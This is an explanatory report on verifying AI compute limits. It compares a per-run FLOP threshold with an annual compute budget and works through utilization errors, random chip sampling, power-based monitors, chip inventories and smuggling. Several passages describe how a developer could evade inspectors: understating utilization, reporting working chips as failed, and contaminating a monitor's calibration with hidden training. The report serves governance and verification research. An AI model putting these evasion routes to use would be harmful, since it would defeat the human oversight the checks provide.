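# Accounting for all of a developer's AI compute compared with detecting only large training runs

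## The two tasks and what each must prove

Compute is the amount of calculation that computer chips carry out. Developers of advanced AI systems need a great deal of it, and they get it from AI chips, which are specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100. These chips do huge numbers of simple arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), in parallel. Many laws and proposals on AI set their limits in compute because AI chips are expensive, they fill large buildings and people can count them. An inspector, who may work for a government, an international body or a private auditor, has to check that developers keep to the limit.

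A developer might have 100,000 H100s in several data centres. The chips form clusters, groups with links fast enough for thousands of chips to share one job. The developer uses them mainly for training, inference and experiments. In training, the chips pass data through a model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour; a training run is this process from start to finish. Inference is running a finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff. Experiments are smaller trials in which researchers test which designs, data and training methods are worth using in a large run.

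A government could limit this developer in two ways. It could forbid any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in the since-revoked US Executive Order 14110. Or it could set a compute budget without limiting the size of individual runs. Here, a compute budget means a fixed yearly total for model development, including both training and experiments.

Under the run limit, the inspector has to show that no job on any chip the developer could use was a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Large-run detection checks only this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold of this kind as "a simple decision rule", which is much of its appeal. Under the budget, the inspector has to establish a total, which can be wrong if any item is missing. This requires full compute accounting, which means checking that all the compute available to the developer in the year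 is counted and matched to declared uses. Any compute that the verified declarations don't explain is unaccounted compute.

### From chips to FLOP

Four quantities fix how much compute a job consumes:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format widely used for training. Utilization, the share of that peak a job achieves, is well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose 10,000 H100s train a model for 90 days, about 7.8 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilization. They would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little under a third of the run limit of 10²⁶. Reaching the limit in 90 days at the same utilization would take about 32,000 chips.

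A training run's compute can also be estimated from the model instead of the hardware. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies* from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, distinguishes hardware-based estimates like the one above from parameter-based ones. A common parameter-based rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. With 400 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens, that also gives about 3.1 × 10²⁵. An inspector who has both estimates can compare them, so a developer who wants to understate a run has to falsify two sets of records consistently.

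For full accounting, the inspector uses the formula in reverse to calculate how many chip-hours the declared job should have taken (a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led from the research organisation RAND, divides the declared operations by the chip's peak hourly output times utilization. The 90-day run comes to 21.6 million chip-hours, which is what 10,000 chips supply in 2,160 hours. The match is exact because the example assumed the utilization. A real inspector has to estimate it, and Baker and colleagues say it can range from below 1 per cent to around 90, depending on the type of job, hardware and implementation. They would have the inspector estimate high, so that a developer cannot gain hidden compute by being more efficient than expected. But if the inspector assumes 50 per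 cent and an honest developer's run achieved 40, a fifth of the run's chip-hours look unexplained.

### Why anyone would want the heavier rule

At 40 per cent utilization, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, more than twelve times the run limit. The developer could use all of it on twenty-five runs of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each without breaking the rule.

Training twenty-five mid-sized models does not produce one giant model, but what the developer learns from them carries over to later runs. Experiments lead to better algorithms, so the next run gets more out of each FLOP, and a finished model can write training data for its successor. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a forecasting project, projected that the leading developer in 2027 would use 35 per cent of its compute for experiments and 20 per cent for such synthetic data. None of this work requires a job above the threshold.

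Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues against delaying only the large runs, because researchers would keep improving their methods during the delay and the improvements would accumulate unused. Lifland calls this a "software overhang". Progress could jump once regulators approved the next run, and rivals could steal the improvements before then.

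A developer might also evade a limit on large runs by splitting its training into smaller ones. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point to "structuring" in finance, where criminals break one transaction into several so that none is large enough to trigger a report. Regulators can respond by broadening what counts as one run. The European Commission's guidelines count synthetic data generation and later fine-tuning towards a model's total, as well as the main training, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) goes further and suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of models, since two models can differ by only a little fine-tuning. Each broader definition gives inspectors more jobs to trace, so enforcing a broadly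 defined run limit already involves some of the work of full accounting.

Several proposals from 2026 apply to the whole organisation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as one option, that companies devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to serving outside customers and 25 per cent to published safety research. The Institute for Progress proposes incentives to move resources out of risky automated research once that research passes a set threshold. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15 per cent cap on compute for improving AI capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period of very fast progress driven by AI systems doing AI research) by a year. They call the estimate rough and think a one-year delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover.

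The main argument for regulating only large training runs is that smaller runs escape the regulatory burden, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts as a key advantage of a training threshold. A budget for all of a developer's compute also covers ordinary experiments. Whether that added burden is worthwhile depends on where one thinks the danger comes from. A limit on run size catches most of the danger if it comes from the few largest models. But if it comes from the speed of the whole research effort, a developer can comply with the limit and still do most of what the rule was meant to prevent.

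### Four claims to verify

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's job into four claims to check. They adapted the scheme from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors ask whether a state's nuclear declarations are both correct and complete. If all four claims hold, then none of the developer's large-scale uses of compute broke the rules. The two rules depend on these claims to different degrees.

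| Claim | Limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run | Annual budget for model development |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are accurate | Needed for large jobs, and for enough of the others to show that they are not pieces of one run | Needed for the size of every development job that matters to the total; for other jobs, enough to show that they are not development |
| Declared uses comply with the rule | Compare each large run with the limit | Decide which jobs count as development, then add them up |
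| Known data centres have no undeclared use | No gap large enough to hold a forbidden run | No gap large enough to push the total over the budget |
| No hidden data centres exist | None that could complete a forbidden run | None that could add materially to the total |

Verifying a budget does not always require every claim in the table. Baker and colleagues note that a cap on the chips a company owns requires only the last claim, because it does not matter how the chips are used. For a rule on development alone, the inspector needs to verify only how the total divides between development and everything else, not the details of inference. To help establish that division, cloud companies could classify the jobs they host, or some chips could be kept in fixed sets that are impractical for training. The fixed sets would probably help less where the budget also covers experiments, since many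 experiments need few chips.

The difference is greatest in the third line. An undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take up about 8 per cent of this developer's year, so the inspector has to rule out a gap of that size. Under a budget the gaps add up, so ten unexplained jobs of 1 per cent each count as much as one job of 10 per cent, even if they are unrelated and none comes near the run limit.

Hidden data centres make both rules harder to enforce, but a run limit gives the inspector a minimum size of site to look for. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At 40 per cent utilization, a secret site of 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days, and a developer could shorten that by linking several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect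 that, as the threshold falls, finding hidden capacity will become intractable before the other parts of enforcement do. A budget sets no such minimum, because a site far too small for a forbidden run can still supply a year of experiments.

A developer that wants to cheat will target whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the whole check is about as strong as its weakest part. The developer can also split its undeclared work between a known data centre and a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a buffer for this, for example by testing each claim for undeclared work half the size that the rule forbids.

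They also restrict their framework to large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Checking anything smaller would require more precise and intrusive methods, eventually extending to consumer hardware. Their methods therefore could not support a budget that counted every small experiment to the last chip-hour. Current law is far from providing even the lighter check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing threshold rules include no independent technical means of confirming that developers report their training compute accurately or disclose every relevant run. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more hopeful about the technology, and lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

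### Where the extra work lies

Full compute accounting requires inspectors and developers to inventory chips, measure their use, reconcile jobs, and classify those jobs by purpose.

The inventory has to cover every chip the developer can use, including rented ones, so ownership records are not enough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, notes in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that some developers rely mainly on capacity they rent from other companies. The inventory can also be large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents (a unit that converts different chips into the number of H100s with the same computing power). A less complete list is enough for detecting large runs, because the inspector can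 leave out any cluster too small to finish a forbidden run in a reasonable time, provided the developer cannot join it to others.

Measuring compute against a budget requires recording chip-hours across all those sites for the whole year. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the units that feed power to the servers. To check a run limit, an inspector often needs only billing records. Heim and colleagues observe that cloud companies already record which hardware a customer rented and for how long, and that a customer's total use is an upper bound on any single job. If the total for the year is below 10²⁶ FLOP, no run can have exceeded that amount, and the inspector doesn't need to examine the customer's work. This check should clear most customers, but never a frontier developer. A company with a million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days at 40 per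 cent utilization, so the inspector would also need to know how many of its chips worked together, and when.

Reconciliation means matching job records against chip counts, meters and bills until the totals agree within a stated error. In the full web version of the reallocation proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) say a developer would have to keep a database of all its workloads, with the chip-hours, chip type, user, time window and, depending on the kind of work, the model and data involved. The developer converts the hours into a common unit and estimates how much capacity sat idle, as spares, during breakdowns or in racks not yet in service. An auditor then verifies the result. The idle share matters because a company could report secret work as downtime. Under a run limit, the inspector can ignore small jobs once it is clear they are not parts of a larger one.

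Classifying compute by purpose requires the most judgement. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosure, 64 per cent of compute goes to research and development that improves capabilities and 4 per cent to research that does not, and a company under a cap has an incentive to report the first kind as the second. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that counting all of a company's work as capabilities work would be simple, but they reject this because they think companies should be free to spend the remaining compute on safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information. They would rather count too much than too little, but they treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. To enforce a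 limit on training runs, an inspector only has to tell large runs from other work, regardless of the researchers' purpose. Heim and colleagues expected large runs to be recognisable because they keep tens of thousands of chips in fairly constant use and exchange little data with outside networks.

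## What the arithmetic says about tolerable error

An inspector can rule out a forbidden run on a developer's known chips without searching for one if the unaccounted compute on those chips is less than the run limit. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe this as the key argument a data centre operator would make: too few unverified operations, or chip-hours, are left over for a violation.

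Dividing both sides by the developer's capacity turns this leftover argument into a test of accuracy:

unaccounted share of compute < threshold ÷ capacity

The right-hand side is the tolerance ratio, the share of compute that can stay unexplained without leaving room for a forbidden run. Detecting large runs this way is full compute accounting with a looser tolerance, so the inspector does the same kind of work but can stop sooner.

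The tolerable error depends on the size of the developer's fleet. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 40 per cent utilization, 100,000 H100s do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is 32 per cent of that, so almost a third of the developer's compute could go unaccounted for without being enough for a training run at the threshold. With a million chips, the figure is 3 per cent.

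| Number of H100s | Tolerance over 90 days | Tolerance over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Fleet too small for a forbidden run | 79% |
| 100,000 | 32% | 8% |
| 1 million | 3% | 0.8% |
| 2.5 million | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The last row is roughly the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates.

The yearly tolerances are smaller because capacity accumulates over time while the threshold stays fixed. The choice of column depends on how long a forbidden run might last. Suppose an inspector accounts for the compute of a million chips every 90 days and accepts 3 per cent unexplained each time. The unexplained compute in each period could be just under 10²⁶ FLOP, but a slow run spread over four periods could reach almost 4 × 10²⁶. To rule out such a run, the inspector has to keep the unexplained total for all four periods below 10²⁶, which brings the tolerance back to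 0.8 per cent. The 3 per cent tolerance is safe only if the inspector has some reason to think that nobody would train for longer than 90 days.

A fixed threshold gets harder to police as fleets grow. Checking for large runs is much easier than full accounting at 100,000 chips, but only slightly easier at a million chips over a year, when the inspector has to explain more than 99 per cent of the compute. A government could raise the threshold as fleets grow, which would hold the tolerance steady but also permit larger runs. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce a limit at one fixed amount of compute indefinitely, since chips are becoming faster and more numerous and algorithms more efficient. They suggest that limits on making and buying chips could keep it enforceable for longer, though with drawbacks. They also think that sensors attached to the outside of chips suit situations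 where a small undeclared fraction is not a major concern, probably the early years of an agreement.

Honest records can also leave some computation unaccounted for. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A third of the operations are repeats that don't appear in the declaration. An inspector who compares declared work with physical operations has to allow for these repeats, and a developer could hide other work within that allowance.

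Shrinking the capacity that must be accounted for is sometimes easier than explaining more of it. Scher and Thiergart favour a form of fixed set in which chips are grouped into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and outside links too slow for joint training. Because a pod can't efficiently take part in a large run, the inspector can leave it out of the sum whatever it is doing. If 700,000 of a million chips were in pods, only 300,000 would need accounting for, and the 90-day tolerance would rise from 3 to 11 per cent. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that better methods of training over slow links could defeat this approach.

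### Checking chips at random

The leftover argument requires the inspector to explain nearly everything a large fleet did, while random checks can find a large run with far less work.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days, at 40 per cent utilization, occupies about 32,000 H100s. In a fleet of a million, a chip picked at random has a 3.2 per cent chance of being one of them. The chance that n checks all miss the run is 0.9678ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding it, that has to fall to 0.05:

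n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9678 ≈ 92

Ninety-two chips out of a million is a remarkably small sample. It works because a single hit settles the matter.

Under a budget, no single chip settles anything. Suppose that 20 per cent of the fleet's compute goes to model development, and the inspector wants to estimate that share to within one percentage point, again with 95 per cent confidence. Each check now shows what one randomly chosen chip was doing in one randomly chosen hour. The standard formula for a proportion gives

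n = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 6,100

where 1.96 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. That is about 66 times as many checks as the search for a run needs.

The gap widens as fleets grow. In a fleet of 10 million, the same run takes up a tenth as large a share, and finding it takes about 930 checks. Estimating a share to within one percentage point still takes about 6,100 checks, but one point of the larger fleet is ten times as much compute. To keep the error to the same number of FLOP, the inspector would need to estimate the share to within a tenth of a point, which takes a hundred times as many checks, or more than 600,000.

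These figures assume that the inspector has a complete list of chips, that the developer can't predict or influence which ones are selected, and that every check is accurate. For the search, a check has to reveal the chip's whole 90 days and the total size of any run it took part in, which one chip doesn't normally show. If a check recognised a forbidden run only half the time, the inspector would need 185 checks. The inspector also has to select chips individually. Checking chips that work on the same job yields mostly the same information, so 6,100 checks in one building would be much less informative than 6,100 spread across the fleet.

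*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 language model, introduced the idea of policing training runs with a random sample of chips. It also proposed a way to check which training run a chip had been used in. At random times, the chip's built-in software would save a copy of the model parameters held in its memory and record a hash, a short code that identifies the copy. The developer would then have to produce a training record (the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model) that leads to exactly those parameters. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to read the hashes and look for tampering.

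To have a chance p of catching a run, the inspector has to examine s chips in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

H is the threshold in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, C is the number of chips, f is the number of copies a chip saves per day and Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period. H ÷ aTC is the share of the fleet that the run occupies, 3.2 per cent in the example above. The next factor is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one copy. The last fraction spreads the checks over the run if the run lasts several monitoring periods.

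Shavit calculated how many checks would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, if each chip saves a copy every ten days on average. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP in a fleet of 100,000 H100s would take 771 checks a year. Catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a fleet of 10 million would take about 6,000.

Shavit then imagined a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching every training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector can do 1,000 checks a year, that would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would require about two dozen. The imagined stock is equivalent to 30 million H100s, and Epoch AI estimated the actual stock at around 20 million at the end of 2025, so the calculation still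 uses roughly the right scale.

A copy of the model saved before a run crosses the threshold H does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. Shavit's scheme therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold. An inspector can correct for this by setting H at half the legal limit. Shavit also suggests that missing a smaller excess may not matter much, because models improve slowly with extra compute.

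A developer can defeat quarterly bookkeeping by stretching a run out, but this barely helps against sampling. A longer run uses fewer chips, so each check is less likely to hit one, but the inspector gets more rounds of checks. Shavit found that the chance of detection falls by less than 5 per cent even for a run a hundred times as long. In the million-chip example, a run of 360 days would occupy only 8,000 chips, and four quarterly rounds of 92 checks would still find it with 95 per cent probability, though perhaps not until it had finished. Spreading the run over more chips for a shorter time doesn't help the developer either. Collusion is a more serious problem, since several companies could each lend a few chips to a shared run. Shavit proposes treating all the companies' chips as one fleet, which would require many more checks.

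A later design, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, also relies on random sampling, but from records the developer has committed to beforehand. The developer has to commit first because, if it knew which records the inspector would pick, it could make sure those were clean.

### Errors that more checks don't remove

The sample sizes so far account only for random error, which comes from the chance selection of chips. This error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of checks, so four times as many checks halve it. The same rule applies to the percentage error in a total from many meters. If 10,000 electricity meters each misread by about 2 per cent, some high and some low, and their errors are independent, the error in their total is only about 0.02 per cent.

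If all 10,000 meters read 2 per cent low, the total is also 2 per cent low, and adding more of the same meters does not reduce this systematic error. For a million H100s over a year, the missing 2 per cent is about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for two forbidden runs.

The systematic error most likely to distort a count of FLOP is a wrong figure for utilization, which inspectors can't read directly from a meter. If a million chips run for a year at 50 per cent utilization and the inspector assumes 40, the inspector will count 1.26 × 10²⁸ FLOP when the chips performed 1.58 × 10²⁸. The difference is about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or more than thirty runs at the limit. The inspector could check every chip in the fleet and still miss it, because every calculation uses the same wrong utilization figure.

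A developer could exploit this without falsifying any jobs. Suppose it truthfully declares 1.26 × 10²⁸ FLOP of permitted work. An inspector who assumes 40 per cent utilisation would conclude that this work kept the whole fleet busy. If the chips actually ran at 50 per cent, the work needed only 800,000 of them, and the other 200,000 were free all year.

To guard against this without flagging too many honest developers, Baker and colleagues would have the inspector assume the best utilization achievable in practice instead of a large overestimate. The inspector could help a less efficient developer reach that level, perhaps with compensation. They note that training already commonly achieves around 50 per cent utilization, and a developer at that level can at most double its output per chip. This limits the error in the assumption, but a factor of two is still far larger than a tolerance of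 0.8 per cent.

Searching for a run by random checks is much less sensitive to utilization. If the developer somehow reached 100 per cent utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would fit on about 12,900 chips instead of 32,000, and the inspector would need about 230 checks instead of 92. That is still few enough that an inspector who is unsure of the utilization can do the extra checks.

But sampling has systematic errors too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an indictment in which prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replica servers with genuine-looking serial-number stickers. If an inspector can't tell a replica from a real server, checking more servers only produces more false confirmations.

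### Counting FLOP or chip-hours

A budget can avoid the utilization problem by setting its limit in chip-hours. Suppose a developer with a million H100s may use a fifth of them for model development. Over a year that is 200,000 chips for 8,760 hours, or about 1.75 billion chip-hours. The inspector counts the chips, the hours and the share spent on development, and the count is the same whether the chips ran at 40 or 50 per cent utilization.

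Chip-hours are also easier to record. Baker and colleagues call them a fairly coarse measure, but one that leaves many physical traces, and the industry already bills by the chip-hour.

To count FLOP directly, an inspector would have to work out how many operations the chips performed from power use and other measurements, and the same measurements can fit several totals. Baker and colleagues give a simplified example with two servers. The first could have done either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second either 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer runs each server on the job it does best, for a total of 400 operations, but tells the inspector that each did the other job. The developer's report then accounts for only 200 operations, leaving the other 200 free for secret work. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector reject any account in which the servers could have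 done more of both jobs by swapping.

A chip-hour budget doesn't measure how much calculation the developer gets from its hours. At 40 per cent utilization, 1.75 billion chip-hours yield 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 50 per cent they yield 3.2 × 10²⁷, a quarter more, without breaking the rule. The developer could also switch to a number format in which the same chip does more operations per second. A limit in chip-hours gives developers a reason to make both changes. Hours on newer chips also have to be converted into H100-equivalents, and developers will favour whichever chips the conversion undervalues. Errors in the conversion are public, though, and the regulator can correct them.

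Utilization can also matter when the inspector checks the other 800,000 chips. Suppose the developer declares that they served customers all year. If the inspector verifies the amount of serving work and converts it to chip-hours assuming 40 per cent utilization, but the chips actually achieved 50, then 640,000 chips were enough to do that work. The remaining 160,000 could have run undeclared experiments, nearly doubling the development budget. Counting chip-hours solves the problem only if the inspector can observe which kind of job each chip was doing and doesn't have to infer the hours from the amount of work done.

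Some people think totals in either unit are too crude. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects that, for an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, verifying only a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and inference won't be enough. This objection is partly to the rules themselves, because even a perfectly measured total doesn't show what the developer built.

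Chip-hours look like a better unit than FLOP for a budget meant to slow a developer's research as a whole. The inspector can count them with much smaller errors. A developer could get more computation from the same chip-hours by raising utilization, but this loophole is limited because utilization can't go above 100 per cent. A limit on individual runs, however, uses FLOP as a rough guide to how capable a model will be, and chip-hours are a worse guide.

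### Room below the limit

An inspector checking a limit on run size can miss some compute, because a forbidden run needs a large block of it. With a compute budget, the tolerable error depends on how much of the budget the developer uses. If the limit is 20 per cent of capacity and the developer declares 10, the inspector can be wrong by almost ten points and still be sure that the developer complied. If the developer declares 19.5, an error of half a point is enough to hide a violation. A small error can also hide a violation when a single run is declared at just under 10²⁶ FLOP.

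The distance has a large effect on the work. Suppose the inspector wants at most a 5 per cent chance of flagging a developer whose declaration is true, and at most a 5 per cent chance of clearing one that really used the full 20 per cent. Assuming perfect random checks, the numbers are roughly these:

| Declared share, with a limit of 20% | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 130 |
| 15% | 620 |
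| 19% | 17,000 |
| 19.5% | 69,000 |

Halving the gap between a developer's compute use and its limit roughly quadruples the number of checks needed. A developer could therefore greatly reduce inspection by staying well under its limit, and a regulator could offer lighter checks in return. But the developer would give up development work it was entitled to do. In a fleet of a million chips, staying five percentage points under the limit means 50,000 chips not used for development.

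More room below the limit also protects against systematic error, which more checks can't correct. If the limit is in FLOP and the inspector assumes 40 per cent utilization when the developer achieves 50, a declared 16 per cent is actually 20. The developer would have to declare less than 16 per cent for that mistake not to matter.

An inspector who can't make enough checks has to choose which mistakes to risk. Suppose a developer declares 19 per cent and the inspector can make only 620 checks. If the inspector raises the alarm at any estimate above 19.5 per cent, an honest developer sets it off about 38 per cent of the time, and a developer that really used 20 per cent escapes about as often. Raising the threshold to 22.7 per cent cuts false alarms to 1 per cent, but then a developer has to use about 26 per cent before the inspector has a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

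Monitoring by power meter involves the same choice. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a way to detect training from a facility's total electricity use. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide, the method found at least 96 per cent of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. That is within about four percentage points of the Neyman–Pearson optimum, the best detection rate any test could achieve at that false-alarm rate. Better analysis of the same data could therefore add very little, and an inspector who wants to miss fewer runs would have to accept more false alarms or collect better data.

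The number of false alarms depends on how often the inspector looks. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, applied separately to every five-minute observation, would produce about three false alarms a day at each honest data centre. Kimpson and colleagues also report results for a full day of observation, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent for the whole run.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after one. If an alarm led straight to sanctions, inspectors would have to set the threshold so high that they would miss many violations. Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, more intrusive methods and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of the chips. Under such a system, an inspector could start with 620 checks and a sensitive alarm, and do the 17,000 only if the result was unclear. Baker and colleagues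 would also allow partial penalties for ambiguous findings, because a developer might otherwise commit many violations that are each too small to distinguish from noise.

A low false-alarm rate does not show that a monitor can detect hidden training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines a monitor that scores a chip's electric current, with an alarm level set so that only 5 per cent of a sample of declared work exceeds it. If the sample includes some hidden training, or a declared job of a kind the monitor has not learned, the alarm level rises. The monitor then flags honest work no more often than before, and sometimes less, so an inspector who only counted false alarms would not notice the problem. In one such case the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. Because the developer supplies the declared work, it could cause this failure deliberately.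 An inspector would notice the failure by occasionally running a known training job past the monitor.

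## Chip records as evidence on whether every chip can be counted

Random checks can't find a chip that is missing from the inspector's list, however large the sample is. A complete inventory gives each chip's serial number, owner, user and location, and records every purchase, transfer, failure and scrapping. US records are far less complete. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, holds licence applications and export filings. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that these cover cumulative shipments, not the chips now on site. BIS does require inventory logs and half-yearly reports from data centres with "validated end user" status, and it could extend that requirement to others.

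To account for all of a developer's compute, an inspector needs a record of the chips at small sites as well as large ones, and an explanation for every chip removed from that record. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips each year. At that rate, a developer with a million H100s would replace 4,500 a year. If it instead reported 10,000 failures a year and kept the 5,500 chips that still worked, after two years it would have 11,000 unrecorded chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine months at 40 per cent utilization. The inspector couldn't easily call 10,000 failures implausible, because the 0.45 per cent figure is based on about five replacements a year, so it would be safer to ask for the failed chips.

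Older chips also belong on the list. The Institute for Progress found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation before its latest. Developers had kept earlier generations in use for frontier training for roughly four years.

New chips are a bigger problem because there are so many of them. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises Epoch AI's data and puts growth at 3.3 times a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, chips more than four years old provide less than 1 per cent of the world's compute, while chips less than a month old provide about 9 per cent. A list one week out of date misses more than 2 per cent, so inspectors would have to register chips as they leave the factory.

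Leasing complicates the list further. According to Epoch AI, cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so an inventory by owner would show almost nothing for either developer. A list by user needs a rule for unclear cases, such as chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. Epoch AI says its choice of rule may change the developers' totals by around 10 to 25 per cent. The tolerance for a fleet of a million chips is 3 per cent at best, so the regulator would have to settle such definitions before anyone started counting.

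### What sales figures can show

Without inventories, analysts estimate the world's stock of AI chips from sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* combines earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and media reports on Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei to estimate a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the figure to January 2026 and reports that the hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power.

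If the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year from Epoch AI's figure of 20 million at the end of 2025, it is about 60 million in early December 2026. Uncertainty in the growth rate alone gives a range of 50 to 73 million. That range is 23 million wide, which is more than the whole stock at the end of 2025.

Some of the other errors push the total in the same direction. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for their own use, though these are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. It also converts chips to H100-equivalents by their maximum speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which ignores differences in memory and software. The conversion works best for training, so it's less reliable for a budget that has to separate training from inference.

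Sales figures are better at showing whom to inspect. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An inspector with access to these five companies' records could therefore account for most of the stock, but not the other 29 per cent, which was about 6 million H100-equivalents. Ownership is also weak evidence of which country's developers use the chips. The totals for China in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, for example, don't include computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

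For a single developer, the most useful record is the seller's list of what it delivered. An inspector can compare that list with the developer's inventory, so hiding a purchase requires the seller's help. This works less well when chips are resold. Nvidia sells partly through server builders and distributors, who sell to a scattered network of resellers, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes tracking every chip through that chain as infeasible.

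### Smuggled chips

Smuggling estimates give some idea of how many chips can go missing from the records when people try to hide them. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of around 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the count to the end of 2025 and estimated a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the time and roughly a third of China's.

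Epoch AI combined two methods to make this estimate. The first added up alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handled. The medians were reassuringly close, at 530,000 and 700,000 respectively. But the first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and any outsider would probably struggle to do much better.

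According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The two counts differ by about 50,000 chips, but the comparison doesn't show where those chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

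Smuggling matters mainly for an agreement between countries. An American developer that can buy chips openly has less reason to use smugglers. Its inspector would do better to look for unreported leases and working chips reported as failed.

### Checking that the chips are still there

Inspectors can visit a data centre, pick a random sample from the inventory and look for the serial numbers. In the smuggling case with the replica servers, prosecutors also allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends checking the credentials of everyone present, examining the labels for tampering and testing that the equipment works. A stronger check is to power up a chip and have it prove its identity with the secret cryptographic key inside it.

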